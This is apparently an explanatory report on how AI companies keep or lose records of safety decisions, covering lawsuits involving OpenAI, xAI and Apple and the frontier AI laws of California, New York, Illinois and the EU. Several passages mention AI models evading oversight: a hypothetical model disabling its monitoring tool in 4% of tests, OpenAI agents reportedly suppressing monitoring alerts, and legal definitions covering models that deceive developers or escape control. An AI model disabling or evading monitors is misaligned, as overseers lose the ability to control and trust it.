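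An information order of this kind gives a company a reason to preserve records on the order's subject even if the company expects no lawsuit. In September 2025 OpenAI would have had to stop deleting staff chats about whether a companion chatbot was safe for teenagers.

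## What has happened to internal records at OpenAI and xAI?

Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's staff stopped deleting those chats. Most of what the public knows about record-keeping at OpenAI and xAI comes from lawsuits, in which each side tries to show that the other has hidden something. Judges have ruled on only some of the accusations. Most of the disputes are about copyright, competition or trade secrets and touch on safety only occasionally. The memo that preceded Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive is a partial exception.

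### The memo behind Altman's removal

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, worked for the company. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors. On 1 October 2025, Sutskever described the events under oath in a deposition (questioning by lawyers before trial) for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

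Sutskever had been talking to the three independent directors about Altman when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo with screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He testified that he was worried the memos would leak. When Musk's lawyer asked what harm a leak would do, he called his worry "a generalized concern". He withheld the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Nothing in this testimony suggests that Sutskever was trying to keep the memo from a court.

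The memo survived even though the email disappeared, and Musk's lawyer had it at Sutskever's deposition as Exhibit 19. He also asked whether the Brockman memo still existed, and Sutskever said that "various lawyers" had a copy, including his own. Sutskever's lawyer then told him not to reveal what his lawyers had told him about who else might have one. Musk's lawyer replied that giving a document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. That is generally right, because privilege protects a request for legal advice, not a document that already existed for another reason.

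Nobody at OpenAI had a duty to create these memos. They were not minutes, and Delaware's rule on minutes doesn't cover conversations between directors outside meetings. It is less clear whether OpenAI had a duty to preserve them, because the FTC had asked in its July 2023 demand how OpenAI assessed risk before a release, and one part of the Altman memo is relevant to that.

Sutskever titled that part "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models before release, and Jason was Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. The dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go through the board. If the FTC's demand covered that episode, as it probably did, OpenAI had to keep a copy of the memo. Sending it by disappearing email wouldn't have breached the duty as long as a complete copy survived.

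The memo involved safety deliberation, or at least a complaint that an executive had misdescribed a safety procedure. But it is weak evidence of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo, because Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had believed Murati and hadn't checked with Kwon. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

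Without the memo, an investigator would have had to rely on people's memories of what the independent directors had read before they fired Altman, which are much weaker evidence. Two years later, Sutskever couldn't say for certain who had asked him for the memo. He also didn't remember how often the board met, but said that this "can be determined", presumably from the company's records.

### An investigation without a written report

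After Altman returned, a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate his removal. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's removal. It found that the old board was entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Their decision, the firm concluded, "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers.

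According to reporting in 2026, WilmerHale never produced a written report. That fits OpenAI's own account, which mentions only that the firm briefed the committee several times. The firm reviewed 30,000 documents, but there seems to be no full statement of its conclusions apart from any notes the lawyers and the committee kept.

A director could defend the choice not to have a written report. The committee had to decide whether to keep Altman, and it could do so after hearing from its lawyers in person. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on advice from a carefully chosen expert, and it doesn't require that advice to be in writing. A written report could also leak, as Sutskever had feared his memo would. Privilege would probably cover the report, but OpenAI might lose that protection if it showed it to regulators or investors. Witnesses who expected their words to appear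 in a document might have said less. The SEC was already examining Altman's communications, so a report critical of anyone would have helped OpenAI's opponents.

These are good reasons for a company worried about lawsuits, but weaker ones for a charity's board, which answers to the public interest and had just told the public that safety was not the issue. Outsiders cannot test that statement without the reasoning behind it. Cruise faced similar risks after its 2023 crash and published its lawyers' findings anyway.

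Delaware's courts do expect a written record in one related situation. If stockholders sue on a company's behalf, the board can appoint an independent committee to investigate, and the committee can ask the court to dismiss the suit. In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the state's Supreme Court held that such a request should include "a thorough written record of the investigation". The rule didn't apply to OpenAI's committee, which wasn't asking a court to dismiss anything, but it does show that judges find it hard to assess an investigation that left no written record.

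The statement about safety is also narrower than it looks. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, responded by citing WilmerHale's finding. Both accounts can be true, because the directors may have had no objection to any particular product and still have cared a great deal about whether Altman was telling them the truth about safety checks. WilmerHale agreed that the old board accurately explained its reasons when it said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid". A full report might have explained how the firm treated the Deployment Safety Board episode, which falls between a concern about safety and one about honesty.

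OpenAI had no duty to put the findings in writing, but it did have a duty to preserve the 30,000 documents, because the SEC had subpoenaed it in December 2023 and Musk first sued it on 29 February 2024, about a week before the committee announced its conclusions. If a court or an attorney general wants to know what the old board knew, those documents will be more useful than the summary.

### What a former finance chief says about xAI

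Sutskever used a disappearing email for one sensitive document. OpenAI alleges that at xAI, disappearing messages were how the company ran.

The allegation comes from a Texas antitrust case. In August 2025 xAI and X Corp., the social media company that Musk also controls, sued OpenAI and Apple over a deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They claim the deal shut out rivals such as xAI's Grok. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI asked the court to find that the plaintiffs had destroyed evidence. It relied mainly on a sworn declaration by a man who was xAI's chief financial officer from April to July 2025 and now works for OpenAI.

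By his account, Signal was "the default way to communicate within the company", and employees at all levels used it for work. John Hering, an investor and friend of Musk, told him to use it as soon as xAI hired him. He and Musk discussed business, including strategy, finances and how Grok compared with competitors' products, only on Signal and on XChat, X's encrypted messaging service. Musk set those messages to delete themselves within a week. Executives' messages disappeared sooner when the information was more sensitive. He had seen less use of email at xAI than at any other company in his 25-year career.

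He also said he didn't recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents or sending him a legal hold, though Musk and xAI were suing OpenAI in another case the whole time he worked there.

He took part in the chats with Musk, so he would know how long those messages lasted, and Musk had publicly advertised XChat's "vanishing messages" in June 2025. His claim that Musk chose short timers "to ensure that communications were not preserved" is weaker because he is inferring Musk's motive, and many people use Signal because they fear hackers or leaks. A former executive who doesn't recall a legal hold may have forgotten one, or the lawyers may have sent it only to other people.

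The motive matters because the harshest penalties under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, depend on an intent to deprive the other side of that evidence. The date the duty to preserve began matters just as much. OpenAI puts it at 10 June 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. He was not threatening to sue, so June 2024 seems too early. OpenAI has a better argument that the duty existed by the summer of 2025, because a plaintiff expects its own lawsuit before anyone else does and the finance chief left only a month before xAI filed. xAI would also have had to keep any messages relevant to the earlier case against OpenAI, whatever its plans for Apple.

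The plaintiffs' answers before the motion gave little information. In November 2025 OpenAI formally asked them to admit that executives and employees had used disappearing messages to discuss matters in the case. They first objected that the request wasn't relevant. On 31 December they denied it, saying they weren't currently aware of any such communications. OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody would be aware of messages that had already disappeared.

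OpenAI asked the judge to treat those answers as admissions, to order everyone at X and xAI to stop using disappearing messages for business, and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector. The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case* reported the motion the week SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI.

### The fight over Musk's messages

X and xAI don't appear to have publicly answered the finance chief's declaration, and no ruling on the February motion appears to be public. In April 2026, they in turn complained that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" their requests for documents, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*.

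The court did rule on a later OpenAI motion, which sought to make the plaintiffs, X and xAI, search Musk's accounts at his other companies. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), magistrate judge Hal Ray held that if an executive conducts company business on other accounts, the company controls those accounts for the purposes of the lawsuit. He gave X and xAI until 3 June to hand over relevant emails from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts, and his texts and XChat messages. Their lawyers told Ray they were still working on the texts and XChats, which suggests they expected to find some.

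X and xAI had produced few of Musk's messages by 29 May. OpenAI told the court it had received ten emails Musk had written, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages (MLex, *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages*, 2026). X and xAI replied that Musk was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate (MLex, *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit*, 2026). The district judge overruled their objections in June, finding reason to believe that Musk had done X or xAI business through his other companies' email (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails*, 2026).

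Ray's ruling settles who has to search for messages, but the February motion still matters because a search can't recover messages that Signal deleted. Apple has since left the case, as *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported in September, but the claims against OpenAI continue. In October the plaintiffs urged the judge to leave the disputed facts to a jury (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). If a jury hears the case, the judge may have to decide what to tell it about the missing messages.

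A Delaware judge reached a firmer view of Signal messages in a case from before xAI existed. In 2022 Musk tried to back out of buying Twitter, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. That October, in *Twitter v. Musk*, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick wrote that she was "forced to conclude" that people on Musk's side had probably let Signal automatically delete relevant messages, which were "irretrievably lost". She put off deciding on a remedy, and never had to decide because Musk bought the company within the month.

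McCormick's finding concerns a different dispute and doesn't prove what happened at xAI. But after 2022 Musk and his lawyers knew that a court would hold expired Signal messages against them, so ignorance would be a poor excuse. In September 2025, in Musk's case against Altman, a federal court in California also found that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with his side's production of text messages.

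### Where safety comes into the Texas case

The Texas dispute concerns the duties to preserve and produce records, and the documents are about competition. The plaintiffs also wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had led its work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. He resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI called the request a "fishing expedition" and that the court refused it because Leike had not worked on the Apple deal and had left before it took effect.

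Ray made a similar decision about Apple. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had praised ChatGPT as the safest chatbot while restricting its own employees' use of AI tools, and asked for every document about those restrictions. Ray ordered Apple to hand over the policies but not the internal discussion behind them. He thought a company could believe ChatGPT was the safest product available and still want rules for its staff.

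Both rulings follow from the ordinary rule that a party must produce only material relevant to the claims in the case. A competitor suing over market access can't use the lawsuit to obtain records of the OpenAI safety staff's internal debates, though a plaintiff claiming that a model was unsafe could ask for them.

If the finance chief is right about xAI, such a plaintiff might find very little there. In July 2025, while the finance chief still worked at the company, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. Staff must have discussed what had gone wrong and whether to go ahead with the launch. If they used Signal with a one-week timer, those messages would have been deleted before the end of the month. The finance chief doesn't say he saw any such discussion, and other people's chats may have had longer timers.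 Deletion may also have been lawful if xAI had no reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation over the episode.

### Why did OpenAI delete its pirated books?

OpenAI has both faced and made accusations of destroying evidence. The earliest accusation against it concerns training data. In 2022, before it launched ChatGPT, the company deleted two datasets of books it had built using Library Genesis (LibGen), an online collection of pirated books. Authors who later sued OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted them.

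OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because nobody was using them. It then withdrew that explanation and claimed that all its reasons were privileged, because lawyers had been involved in the decision. The authors asked for the internal Slack messages in which employees discussed the deletion.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the New York copyright cases, ruled for the authors in November 2025. She had read the Slack messages privately and found that most contained no request for legal advice. In one channel, a lawyer's only contribution was to suggest changing the name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". She ordered OpenAI to hand over those messages, along with its lawyers' communications about the deletion. She thought OpenAI had given up any privilege over the lawyers' communications by changing its position and by arguing that it had acted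 in good faith. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The second part of that ruling is easier to challenge. A company can claim it acted in good faith without relying on its lawyers' advice, and judges differ on when such a defence gives the other side access to that advice. The first part applies an ordinary rule to a new kind of record. Inviting a lawyer to a Slack channel doesn't make the channel privileged, just as labelling the Larkfield safety memo "privileged and confidential" doesn't protect it when nobody was asking for legal advice.

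The deletion raises the question of whether OpenAI had a duty to preserve the books. OpenAI's best defence is that no author had sued it in 2022. The authors can reply that a company expecting no trouble has little reason to have lawyers discuss removing pirated books. If OpenAI claimed work-product protection for messages from 2022, it would be saying that it already expected litigation, and so come close to admitting that it had to keep the books. Attorney-client privilege doesn't have that drawback, because people often ask for legal advice without expecting a lawsuit.

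Both sides fought hard because of the money at stake. Under US copyright law, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful, and a message showing that staff knew the books were pirated would help to prove that. The dispute doesn't concern model safety, but it shows how an AI company's internal debate can come out years later through a lawsuit about something else if, as in this case, nobody has deleted the Slack messages.

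### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI over its training data in December 2023, and the same judges are handling the case. In one of several disputes over lost evidence, the newspaper's lawyers said in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased a week's worth of the lawyers' searches through the training data, though they had no reason to think it was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change in settings that the newspaper had asked for.

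The next dispute was over ChatGPT's answers to its users. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all of them, including those in conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. In June Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users deleted their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September.

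This was an unusually broad use of the duty to preserve. A company normally decides what is relevant and saves that, but here a judge told OpenAI to keep nearly everything from one of the world's most popular products before anyone knew how much of it was relevant. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) advises other companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. It also suggests keeping figures on the cost and privacy burden of such an order, to persuade a judge to end it.

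The same advice would work for safety records. If an AI company could pause deletion for one team's chat channels, it could preserve them after an incident without saving every message in the company, and it would have no excuse for letting them expire.

Wang also dealt with employees' personal accounts. The newspaper wanted direct messages that OpenAI's staff had sent on X. OpenAI said it didn't control them, because a California law forbids employers to ask for access to workers' social media. Wang still ordered partial production, according to SDNY Blog. Her order and Ray's both reject the argument that a business message is out of reach because it sits in an account the company doesn't run. Researchers who argue about AI safety in private messages on X should probably not assume that courts can't reach those messages.

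The latest and most serious accusation came in July 2026, when The New York Times asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly lying and destroying evidence. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. The dispute is again about the duty to preserve evidence. Because the case concerns copyright, any missing material is unlikely to include debates about whether a model was safe to release.

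### Apple's accusation

Apple sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that OpenAI stole trade secrets as it moved into hardware. More than 400 former Apple employees have joined OpenAI. One of them, engineer Chang Liu, left Apple in January and kept using his Apple-issued MacBook.

Apple told the court on 31 August that OpenAI had only recently handed over the laptop, and that it showed Liu sending "instructions for destroying evidence" to an OpenAI colleague, who agreed to follow them. Apple also said that Liu had downloaded a confidential circuit diagram and used it at work, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026).

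OpenAI replied that Liu had opened Apple's files to help former colleagues with their Apple work, and that the files were irrelevant to his new job. It blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures" for leaving him with access. In the replies that Claims Journal quotes, OpenAI defends what Liu did with the files but doesn't address the alleged instruction to destroy evidence. Apple had asked for an order stopping OpenAI from using its secrets, and the judge had set a hearing for 1 October.

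Even if Apple is right about the message, it shows the conduct of two employees, not a company policy like the one OpenAI alleges at xAI. The law may still hold OpenAI responsible for what its staff delete, and Liu could face criminal charges if he destroyed material to keep it out of a federal lawsuit. The case doesn't concern safety deliberations, but it suggests how such an instruction can come to light, since Apple's lawyers found this one on a laptop that the engineer should have returned when he left.

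## What do the laws on frontier AI require companies to keep?

The rules in those lawsuits apply to anyone who goes to court. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically for companies that train the most powerful AI models. These laws require the companies to put some safety matters in writing, mostly policies and test results. The EU's code of practice also asks a company to explain why it went ahead with a model. None of the laws requires a record of the discussion that led to the decision or bans self-deleting messages.

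Coverage under the American laws depends on the computing power used to train a model and on the developer's revenue. Under the European law, it depends mainly on the model. Being publicly listed makes no difference. OpenAI has the same safety duties under these laws as Anthropic, whose listing in November didn't add any.

### Who California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

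Under California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

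Larkfield, with $700 million in revenue, is a large frontier developer. Any laboratory that trains a model of that size within a rich group, such as Alphabet or SpaceX, is also one, because the group's revenue counts towards the limit. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product in July, would be an ordinary frontier developer if it trained such a model. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to them.

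The threshold also excludes models trained with less computing power, however capable they are. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions.

### What California wants in writing

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

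The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include how the company reviews test results and safety measures when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model used in-house gets around the systems meant to oversee it. The company chooses its own thresholds and procedure.

That freedom extends to records. Larkfield could promise in its framework that a named committee will write down its reasons before every release. Releasing a model without that document would then break the law, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework. If the framework doesn't cover recording decisions, SB 53 doesn't separately require it.

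The law requires a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. An outsider can therefore learn why Larkfield relaxed a rule, but not why the board thought a particular model complied with it.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Most of its contents are basic, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the document developers usually publish with a model to describe its testing.

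Larkfield's report would probably have to address the monitoring problem, since a model that switches off its monitor may be able to escape control. A summary could say that the model "occasionally" disabled the tool and leave out the 4% figure. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it protects statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. If the attorney general challenged the wording, the safety team's memo could become important evidence of whether it met that standard.

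If the board had voted to hold the model back, Larkfield wouldn't have had to publish a transparency report. A company also doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only in-house.

### Five years for whatever the company blacks out

SB 53 contains one duty to retain records. When a developer publishes a required document, it may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't state when the five years begin.

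This duty covers very little. If Larkfield writes "4% of test runs" in its transparency report and then blacks out the number, it has to keep the number. If it never puts the number in the report, it has redacted nothing, and SB 53 doesn't require it to keep the test logs behind the summary. A company that wants to keep as few records as possible is therefore better off writing a vague report than redacting a detailed one.

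Enforcement is also weak. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, but failing to keep redacted material isn't a listed violation. The listed violations are failing to publish or send a required document, misleading the public, failing to report an incident and breaching the framework. An attorney general could argue that a redacted report doesn't comply with the law if the company has discarded the original, though no court appears to have considered this. The law doesn't expressly give the state a right to inspect the unredacted version, so officials would have to use their general investigative powers.

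### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

This is a useful supplement to the transparency report because a model can be dangerous long before anyone outside the company can use it. The state gets a copy that the company can't later delete, but the copy is only a summary and covers only assessments the company has made.

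Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it need not cover who knew about the danger beforehand.

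Few events qualify. Most of the categories cover only events in which someone was hurt or a catastrophic risk came about. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but this counts only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Larkfield's 4% figure came from tests, so Larkfield might never have to report the problem. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That looks closer to the definition, depending on whether the agents used deception and how much danger they posed.

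### Staff warnings that must reach the directors

SB 53 reaches company boards most directly through its additions to California's Labor Code. A large developer must set up an internal channel through which employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report safety concerns anonymously. To use it, an employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

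The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and on anything it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold it from that person but must still share it with the others.

Larkfield's head of safety testing sent her memo to the chief executive and the general counsel, and it went no further. SB 53 would protect her from retaliation for sending it if she reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic, because the law covers warnings to a person with authority over her. But it wouldn't require the chief executive to pass the memo on. If she had sent the same memo through the anonymous channel, Larkfield would have had to show it to the directors within the quarter.

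They might still have arrived too late. Larkfield released the model a week after the vote, and a company that reports to its directors every three months could comply by sending the warning in June. She would also have had to describe the problem as a catastrophic risk or a breach of the framework. A concern that the agent might delete customers' databases wouldn't have been enough by itself.

The law doesn't expressly require the reports to be in writing, set a period for keeping them or oblige directors to discuss them. But it's hard to see how a company could run an anonymous channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports without creating a file. That file would make it harder for directors to say later that nobody had warned them, which is often the central issue in an oversight claim. Stockholders might not be able to inspect it, though. Delaware's list of records open to inspection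 covers papers the board received in connection with an action it took, and quarterly reports of staff complaints may not relate to any such action.

The channel seems a better source of dissent than the published documents, because an employee writes the warning and the law requires the company to share the disclosure itself.

### New York's longer retention rules, and their repeal

New York came close to adopting a much stronger duty. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required developers to keep the evidence behind their safety claims. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".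 She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the bill that amends it (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | Signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a safety plan | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
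| Keeping the safety plan | Full copy, with the date of every revision, while the model is deployed plus five years | Only the parts blacked out in the published version, for five years |
| Keeping test records | Enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, while the model is deployed plus five years | No duty |
| State access to the plan | On request, with redactions only where federal law requires them | No express right to the unredacted plan |
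| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | Ninety days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose Larkfield released its model in March 2027 and withdrew it in March 2030. Under the original text, it would have had to keep its records of the monitoring tests until March 2035. An investigator could have rerun the tests and checked whether the 4% figure was right. Under the amended law, Larkfield could delete those records as soon as it had published its summary, unless it expected a lawsuit or another rule applied.

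Even the original version didn't cover the reasons for a release. It would have covered the safety team's test results but not their recommendation to wait eight weeks, and the directors could have kept arguing on Signal. The state would also have had a right to see the safety plan but not the test records.

The only remaining retention duty is the five-year rule for redacted material, which is worded nearly the same as California's. The December text made failing to keep a record a violation, with a fine of up to $10 million. The amended list of violations resembles California's and leaves out retention, so the penalty for breaking the five-year rule has largely disappeared.

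The change in who must have a plan particularly helps well-funded laboratories with little revenue. Under the December text, a start-up that had spent enough on training had to prepare a plan before deploying its first model. Now it doesn't need one until its revenue passes $500 million. This exempts a company such as Safe Superintelligence while its outside investors may be the only people asking questions.

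The amendment also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, that can write rules requiring further reporting or publication. The office might use that power to have test details included in a document it holds, though the text doesn't mention restoring the old retention periods. New York has no equivalent of California's staff channel.

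Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years. This is one of the few requirements that differ between privately held and publicly traded developers. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded one must name only those who own 50% or more. The statement shows who might influence a safety decision, but not how the company made it.

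### Illinois sends in an auditor

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's wording, including the five-year rule for redactions and the quarterly staff reports to directors. The duties to staff begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

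From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, explain the rationale for it and assess the company's internal controls. The company must keep an unredacted copy of the report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, the same retention period that New York dropped. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

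The audit gives companies a practical reason to document their decisions, which the other state laws mostly don't. If Larkfield's framework promised a review of safety measures before each release, the auditor would want proof that the review took place. Approved minutes or a signed memo would be enough. If Larkfield could offer only five directors' recollections, the auditor might have to report that the company couldn't show it had followed its own rules.

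The audit checks compliance, so it may not show whether a release decision was sensible. The report includes the reasons for a release only if the company departed from the rules. The auditor can't recover deleted messages, and the company may stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. An auditor who saw a revealing memo in 2028 might leave without a copy, and the law doesn't require the company to keep the memo afterwards.

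### The EU asks why the company went ahead

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they are based. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the model's training process, testing process and test results. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) or national authorities if they ask. Businesses that build the model into their own products are entitled to a narrower set of information.

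Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and keep track of serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This applies to an American company that sells into Europe without an establishment there, even if nobody has ever sued it.

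A code of practice that experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025 gives more detail. The Commission offers it as a way for companies to demonstrate compliance, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* provides a standard form for meeting the basic documentation duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the form covers details such as datasets, computing power and energy use, and signatories must keep it for at least ten years. These are facts about the model, so a company could complete the form without revealing that anyone had doubts about releasing it.

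The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to requiring a record of deliberation. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept, who is responsible for them and how outsiders can influence a decision to proceed. Each update needs a version number and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to each framework or update within five business days of confirming it.

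The company must also review its framework at least once a year after the model goes on the market, and record each time it didn't follow the framework and why. California's SB 53 also requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, but doesn't require them to record lapses.

The chapter also requires a report to the AI Office for each model. In it, the company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold and describe how it decided to go ahead. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. They don't need to compile this material in one place until the office asks for it.

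If Larkfield had signed the code and sold the model in Europe, it would have had to explain why a model that disabled its monitor in 4% of test runs was safe enough to release. Saying that management presented the test results and the directors discussed them wouldn't be enough. But the report could still describe the decision as a board vote after a review of the evidence, without naming the two directors who objected or mentioning the competitor's launch. Because the company would be writing for a regulator, it would probably leave out its most candid reasons.

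The directors could also keep using their Signal group, since the code requires a record of the decision and not of the messages around it. If they had settled the matter in that group and recorded it nowhere else, Larkfield would have nothing to show the AI Office. There is a similar problem with serious incidents. According to the safety chapter's introduction, information about their causes "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of them, so companies need to document it beforehand. A duty that begins only when someone expects a lawsuit can't ensure that they do. Signatories must keep the relevant documentation on incidents for at least five years.

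### What changed in Europe in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

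The AI Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The law firm Cooley notes that the duties on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers kept their original dates. Frontier developers therefore gained no extra time to prepare their safety documentation.

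Signing the code doesn't prove that a company has complied with the Act, and Samwald and colleagues describe adherence to the code as less than conclusive evidence. A company that didn't sign still has to comply with the Act and would need another way to show the AI Office how it had assessed the risks. The office hasn't had its powers for long and doesn't appear to have published a decision on whether a company's explanation for releasing a model was good enough.

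### Bills before Congress

No federal law requires AI developers in general to keep records of safety decisions. Three proposals in Congress would create duties to write documents or show them to the government.

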